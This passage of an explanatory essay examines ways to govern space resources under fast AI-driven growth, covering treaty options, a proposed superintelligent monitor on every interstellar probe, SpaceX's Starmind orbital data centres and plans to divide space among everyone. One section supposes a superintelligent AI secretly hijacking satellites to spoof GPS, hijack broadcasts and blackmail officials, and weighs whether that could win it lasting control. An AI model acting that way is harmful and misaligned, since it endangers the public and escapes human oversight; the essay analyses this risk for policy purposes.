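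MacAskill thinks political leaders might want to slow such growth, because an economy that doubled every six months could threaten their own position. The United States could limit how much power generation it builds each year, and China could do the same for as long as the United States kept its word. Such cooperation works only if each side can detect cheating before the cheater gains a lasting lead. In the example of the two countries, a year of undetected cheating would be a setback for the other country if economies doubled every year, and a near-total defeat if they doubled every month.

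### Bans, triggers and expiry dates

MacAskill suggests several ways to restrict space resources. Governments could ban the ownership or use of certain types or quantities of them, or require multilateral approval before anyone claims or uses them. Non-binding agreements and informal norms would be weaker options. A rule could also take effect only when an intelligence explosion begins, or when the space economy reaches 1% of the size of Earth's.

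New space laws and treaties could also include a clause on travel beyond the Solar System. The clause could require international agreement before anyone travels there or claims resources there, or it could allow only missions that inspectors have verified as scientific.

All these rules would bind states, and companies through the states that license them. They would affect an AI system only when a person or an organisation refused it a launch, a licence or a purchase. How well each rule would work depends on whether anyone could detect a breach and stop it before the violator benefited.

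| Option | How a breach would show | Chance of stopping it in time |
|---|---|---|
| Ban on a type of resource, such as metal from asteroids | Launches, then activity at a forbidden body | Good while every mission starts from a known site on Earth |
| Cap on the quantity used | A total that someone has to add up across all users | Poor, because each new mine looks as legal as the last |
| Multilateral approval | A launch without approval | Good before launch, if the launching state cooperates |
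| Rule triggered by an intelligence explosion | Results inside AI companies, which may keep them secret | Poor if the leader is already far ahead when the rule starts |
| Rule triggered by the size of the space economy | Economic statistics, usually months late | Good at ordinary growth rates, poor at monthly doublings |
| Clause on travel beyond the Solar System | The construction or departure of a probe | Good before departure, very poor afterwards |

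Several of the more promising proposals depend on controlling launches from Earth. Rockets are hard to hide, few places can launch them, and a government can refuse permission. That control would weaken once factories beyond Earth could build spacecraft from local materials. Banning the first self-sufficient factory would probably be easier than policing what later ones made.

The economic trigger depends on how the space economy is defined. On a broad definition, it already exceeds $600 billion, or about 0.5% of world output, so it could trigger the rule after one more doubling. Much of that money comes from satellite services that don't involve extracting resources. If the rule counted only materials extracted and used in space, the present total would be close to zero. Starting from 1%, the space economy would need fewer than seven doublings to match the Earth's present output.

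MacAskill thinks the clause on travel beyond the Solar System could pass without much resistance. That is plausible, since no company has a business there to defend. But the clause's exception for science could cause the same trouble as the one in Antarctica, because a small self-copying probe might look much like a research mission.

MacAskill also wants major new laws and institutions to expire after perhaps 20 years unless governments renew them. He argues that nobody yet knows enough to decide permanently how people should use space. He cites the precedent of Intelsat, an international project that built the first global communications satellite network under interim agreements. Negotiations on permanent terms began after five years, and those terms took effect four years later. The temporary start helped persuade other countries to join the United States.

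An expiry date is riskier if growth is fast, because 20 annual doublings would multiply the space economy by a million before the first renewal. MacAskill mentions that a law could instead expire after a certain amount of computation. That makes sense if more computation means that people and AI systems have thought harder about the question. But it would also end the protection sooner if AI advanced quickly, which is when a resource grab would be most likely.

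### A monitor on every probe

Nobody at home can realistically stop a probe once it has left for another star, so Forethought's *A nightwatchman on every probe* (2026) proposes requiring every probe that leaves the Solar System to carry a superintelligent AI. The AI would enforce a short list of universal rules in any colony the probe founded. The name comes from the philosopher Robert Nozick's "nightwatchman state", which does nothing beyond protecting property, enforcing contracts and defending its citizens.

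Ordinary law enforcement would fail between galaxies. If settlers conquered an occupied galaxy, the inhabitants of neighbouring galaxies might not find out for millions of years, and might then prefer to strengthen their own defences rather than intervene. Even if every colony could defend itself, a single rogue colony could waste resources in a race to claim more stars, or create suffering on an enormous scale. It might also find a way to destroy everything within its reach, though nobody knows whether physics allows this.

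The monitor would have to remain more powerful than anyone else in the colony. It would watch factories and new AI systems, block forbidden activities and prevent any probe from leaving without a copy of the monitor. It could also enforce contracts between distant colonies and perhaps collect taxes. "Legitimate authorities" could send it new rules.

This would work only if no unmonitored probe left first, so the proposal needs the same control over departures as MacAskill's clause, in every country and on every inhabited body. It also needs nearly perfect machines. Forethought asks for 100% reliability, which it says is impossible today but may become possible with backups, error correction and mathematically verified software.

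The number of colonies shows how demanding this is. Bostrom and colleagues put the number of reachable stars at 10¹⁸ or more. If there were one monitor for each of 10¹⁸ stars, and each had an independent 1 in 10¹⁸ chance of failing, the chance of at least one failure would be:

1 − (1 − 10⁻¹⁸)^(10¹⁸) ≈ 63%

Identical monitors could all fail together, since a bug in one would be in all of them. Engineers could reduce that risk by building monitors to different designs, but more designs would increase the chance that at least one had a serious flaw, a trade-off Forethought acknowledges.

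The monitor is the greatest danger. It would probably have to watch every large industrial site in each star system, and whoever controlled its updates would have power over every colony. If its first rules were bad, people might never be able to correct them. Forethought would probably oppose its own proposal without strong guarantees that the monitor would enforce only the narrow universal rules. It also suggests that monitors could switch off once galaxies had drifted too far apart to affect one another.

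The nightwatchman is the only one of these proposals that acts on the spot, so it is the best at stopping a breach by colonists. It is also the worst if the monitor itself breaks the rules, because it is designed so that nobody in the colony can overpower it. *Cyber, Nano, and AGI Risks*, by Peterson, Miller and Duettmann, describes a less centralised defence against attacks with advanced nanotechnology, in which many automated watchers also watch one another and act against any that malfunction. No single party would control such a network, but watchers that shared a flaw could still fail together.

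### What an AI system could do with satellites

An AI system could gain something from space without reaching another star. By May 2026 about 15,800 active satellites were orbiting the Earth, and many operators had weak defences against hackers. Suppose a superintelligent system secretly took control of several hundred to several thousand commercial satellites, but had no robots, factories or human agents on the ground.

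An advanced AI with access to satellites could cause disruption quickly. False GPS signals can mislead aircraft and disrupt mobile phone networks, which use GPS to keep time. The AI could also take over television broadcasts. By combining satellite images with the radio signals that ships and aircraft emit, it could learn enough to trade profitably or blackmail officials.

Holding on to power would be much harder. A complete GPS outage would cost the United States about $1 billion a day, roughly a tenth of the daily cost of COVID-19. Backup atomic clocks can keep adequate time for three days to eight months, depending on the type. Less than 5% of the world's communications travel by satellite. Once an attack became obvious, operators could repair or shut down the ground stations involved, and several countries could destroy the satellites.

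An AI that controlled only space assets could not replace those it lost, while governments could rebuild on the ground. Space assets alone would therefore probably not give an AI lasting control, though they could make it more dangerous if it also had other weapons or human allies. This conclusion assumes that the AI cannot build or launch its own satellites, which would no longer be true if it ran a factory beyond Earth. Spying would be the hardest use of space assets to detect.

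### A million data centres in orbit

Several companies want to put AI hardware in orbit, where satellites can collect sunlight almost continuously. On 30 January 2026, SpaceX asked the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) for permission to operate up to a million satellites as data centres. In its application, SpaceX called the system a "first step" towards a civilisation that can "harness the Sun's full power" (quoted in FCC 2026).

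The FCC approved the system, called Starmind, on 25 November. According to *FCC Approves Elon Musk's One Million Orbital Data Centers* (Smith, 2026), SpaceX must launch one satellite by November 2033, a tenth of the total by 2035, half by 2038 and the rest by 2040. The FCC sets such deadlines to stop operators from tying up radio frequencies that others want. The licence therefore encourages SpaceX to expand. If SpaceX waited until the first deadline to launch a satellite, it would need to launch about 137 a day for the next two years to meet the 2035 deadline.

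The Secure World Foundation, which works on the sustainable use of space, lists nine companies with plans for orbital data centres, five of them American. *SpaceX “Starmind” Constellation* (David, 2026) reports that the FCC is still reviewing other applications and intends to decide them "expeditiously". The objections to Starmind that Smith reports concern collisions, pollution from satellites burning up, and the night sky, not how much computing power one company should control in orbit. The FCC said that effects on the environment and astronomy were outside its jurisdiction.

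Canales (2026), in *Starmind*, expects a pilot fleet at most. SpaceX says in its filing that its goal of adding 100 gigawatts of orbital computing a year will take thousands of launches annually. By Canales's count, regulators have approved or cleared about 145 Starship launches a year, and the rocket has reached orbit only twice. In four independent cost models, orbital computing costs roughly one and a half to more than three times as much as the same capacity on the ground. Canales used to work for Viasat, a satellite company that opposed the licence, but the launch comparison relies largely on SpaceX's own figures.

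Cooling is another difficulty, because a satellite can lose heat only by radiating it. At 60°C, each side of a radiator panel gives off at most about 700 watts per square metre, so 100 gigawatts of computing would need at least 70 square kilometres of panels. SpaceX says its satellites will still cut the power needed for cooling by an order of magnitude, since they need no chillers or fans.

Leicht argues in *escape velocity* that outsiders underestimate the industry's progress. Thousands of Starlink satellites already communicate with one another, so companies mainly have to make satellites bigger and fit them with AI chips. Google and Nvidia are also working on the technology, and SpaceX plans to start deploying thousands of AI satellites from a new factory in Texas as soon as late 2027. A working demonstration seems likely within a few years, but it would not show that a million satellites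 were affordable.

Even SpaceX's target of a hundred gigawatts is small next to the resources MacAskill has in mind. It is less than a millionth of the sunlight that reaches the Earth, and a far smaller fraction of the Sun's total output. Starmind matters more as a precedent, because a company gets a licence and a reason to invest before governments have discussed any limit.

The best-known plans for the Moon involve factories for data-centre satellites rather than data centres on the surface. The Space Review's *Musk's Moon mania* reports that Elon Musk told employees of his AI company, xAI, about a "Moonbase Alpha" that would build the satellites and launch them with a mass driver, which accelerates cargo electromagnetically. Universe Today quotes his claim that this could put 500 to 1,000 terawatts of AI satellites into deep space each year and capture "a non-trivial percentage of the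 sun's power". At a constant 1,000 terawatts a year, reaching even 1% of the Sun's power would take nearly 4 billion years, so his claim makes sense only if production keeps growing exponentially.

Patrick Suermann, a construction scientist, told Scientific American that a lunar satellite factory would probably make economic sense because launches from the Moon need less fuel. But fuel has usually been a small part of the price of a launch, and the savings would have to pay for building the factory.

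Governments could fairly easily detect a breach of a limit on orbital data centres because they can track satellites in low orbit. The FCC can also refuse further licences. SpaceX plans to keep radio links for emergency commands, which would help it shut down a satellite unless the AI had taken over those links. A factory on the Moon would be harder to control. Other countries could probably see its launches, but they could not prevent them by closing a launch site on Earth.

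MacAskill suspects that governments do not discuss large-scale limits seriously because they think very rapid expansion within 10 to 30 years is almost impossible. If they are right, a ban would require few sacrifices for decades. That makes it easier to accept, but it also gives politicians little reason to spend time on it.

### Leaving space open or dividing it up

The United States is currently permissive about private extraction. When the FCC approved Starmind, FCC chairman Brendan Carr said that the system and its competitors would "extend America's lead in Super Intelligence". Carr treats this advantage as a reason to hurry, while MacAskill gives the same kind of advantage as a reason for restraint.

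Supporters of open access can reasonably argue that a ban would hold back only the countries that obeyed it, and that competition among many companies would spread resources more widely than a permit system run by a few governments. These arguments are persuasive if latecomers can catch up, but with monthly doublings, the first company to start could take almost everything before a competitor was ready. It would have broken no rule, so other countries could stop it only by changing the law in time or using force.

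Peterson and colleagues propose dividing space among everyone instead. Every person alive would receive an equal, tradeable share of all unclaimed resources in the universe on "Inheritance Day", an idea from the engineer Eric Drexler's 1986 book *Engines of Creation*. They expect human labour to lose most of its economic value once machines surpass people in general intelligence, while returns on capital become extraordinary, so people who owned some capital could still live well.

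Sharing out unclaimed resources would take nothing from existing owners, so it might meet less opposition than redistributing wealth on Earth. It would also avoid a wasteful race to occupy territory. Peterson and colleagues would release each person's share gradually from a trust, because almost nobody has managed such property. A trust could also stop people from selling their shares cheaply to an AI company, or to an AI system with the right to own property, before they knew what the shares were worth.

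Peterson and colleagues quote the investor Jaan Tallinn, who calculates that a single galaxy would provide about 50 star systems for every person alive. But they admit that nobody has worked out what an equal share would be, since people value resources differently. The Outer Space Treaty also bars countries from appropriating celestial bodies, so governments would probably need a new agreement before they could grant ownership of them.

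Tradeable shares would give billions of people a reason to object if a company or an AI system seized an asteroid. However, most owners would be on Earth, unable to see what was happening to their property or defend it. Drexler's plan relied on "active shields", automated defences that would protect owners from aggression and theft. Someone would have to build these defences before the first theft and make sure that they did not take the property themselves.
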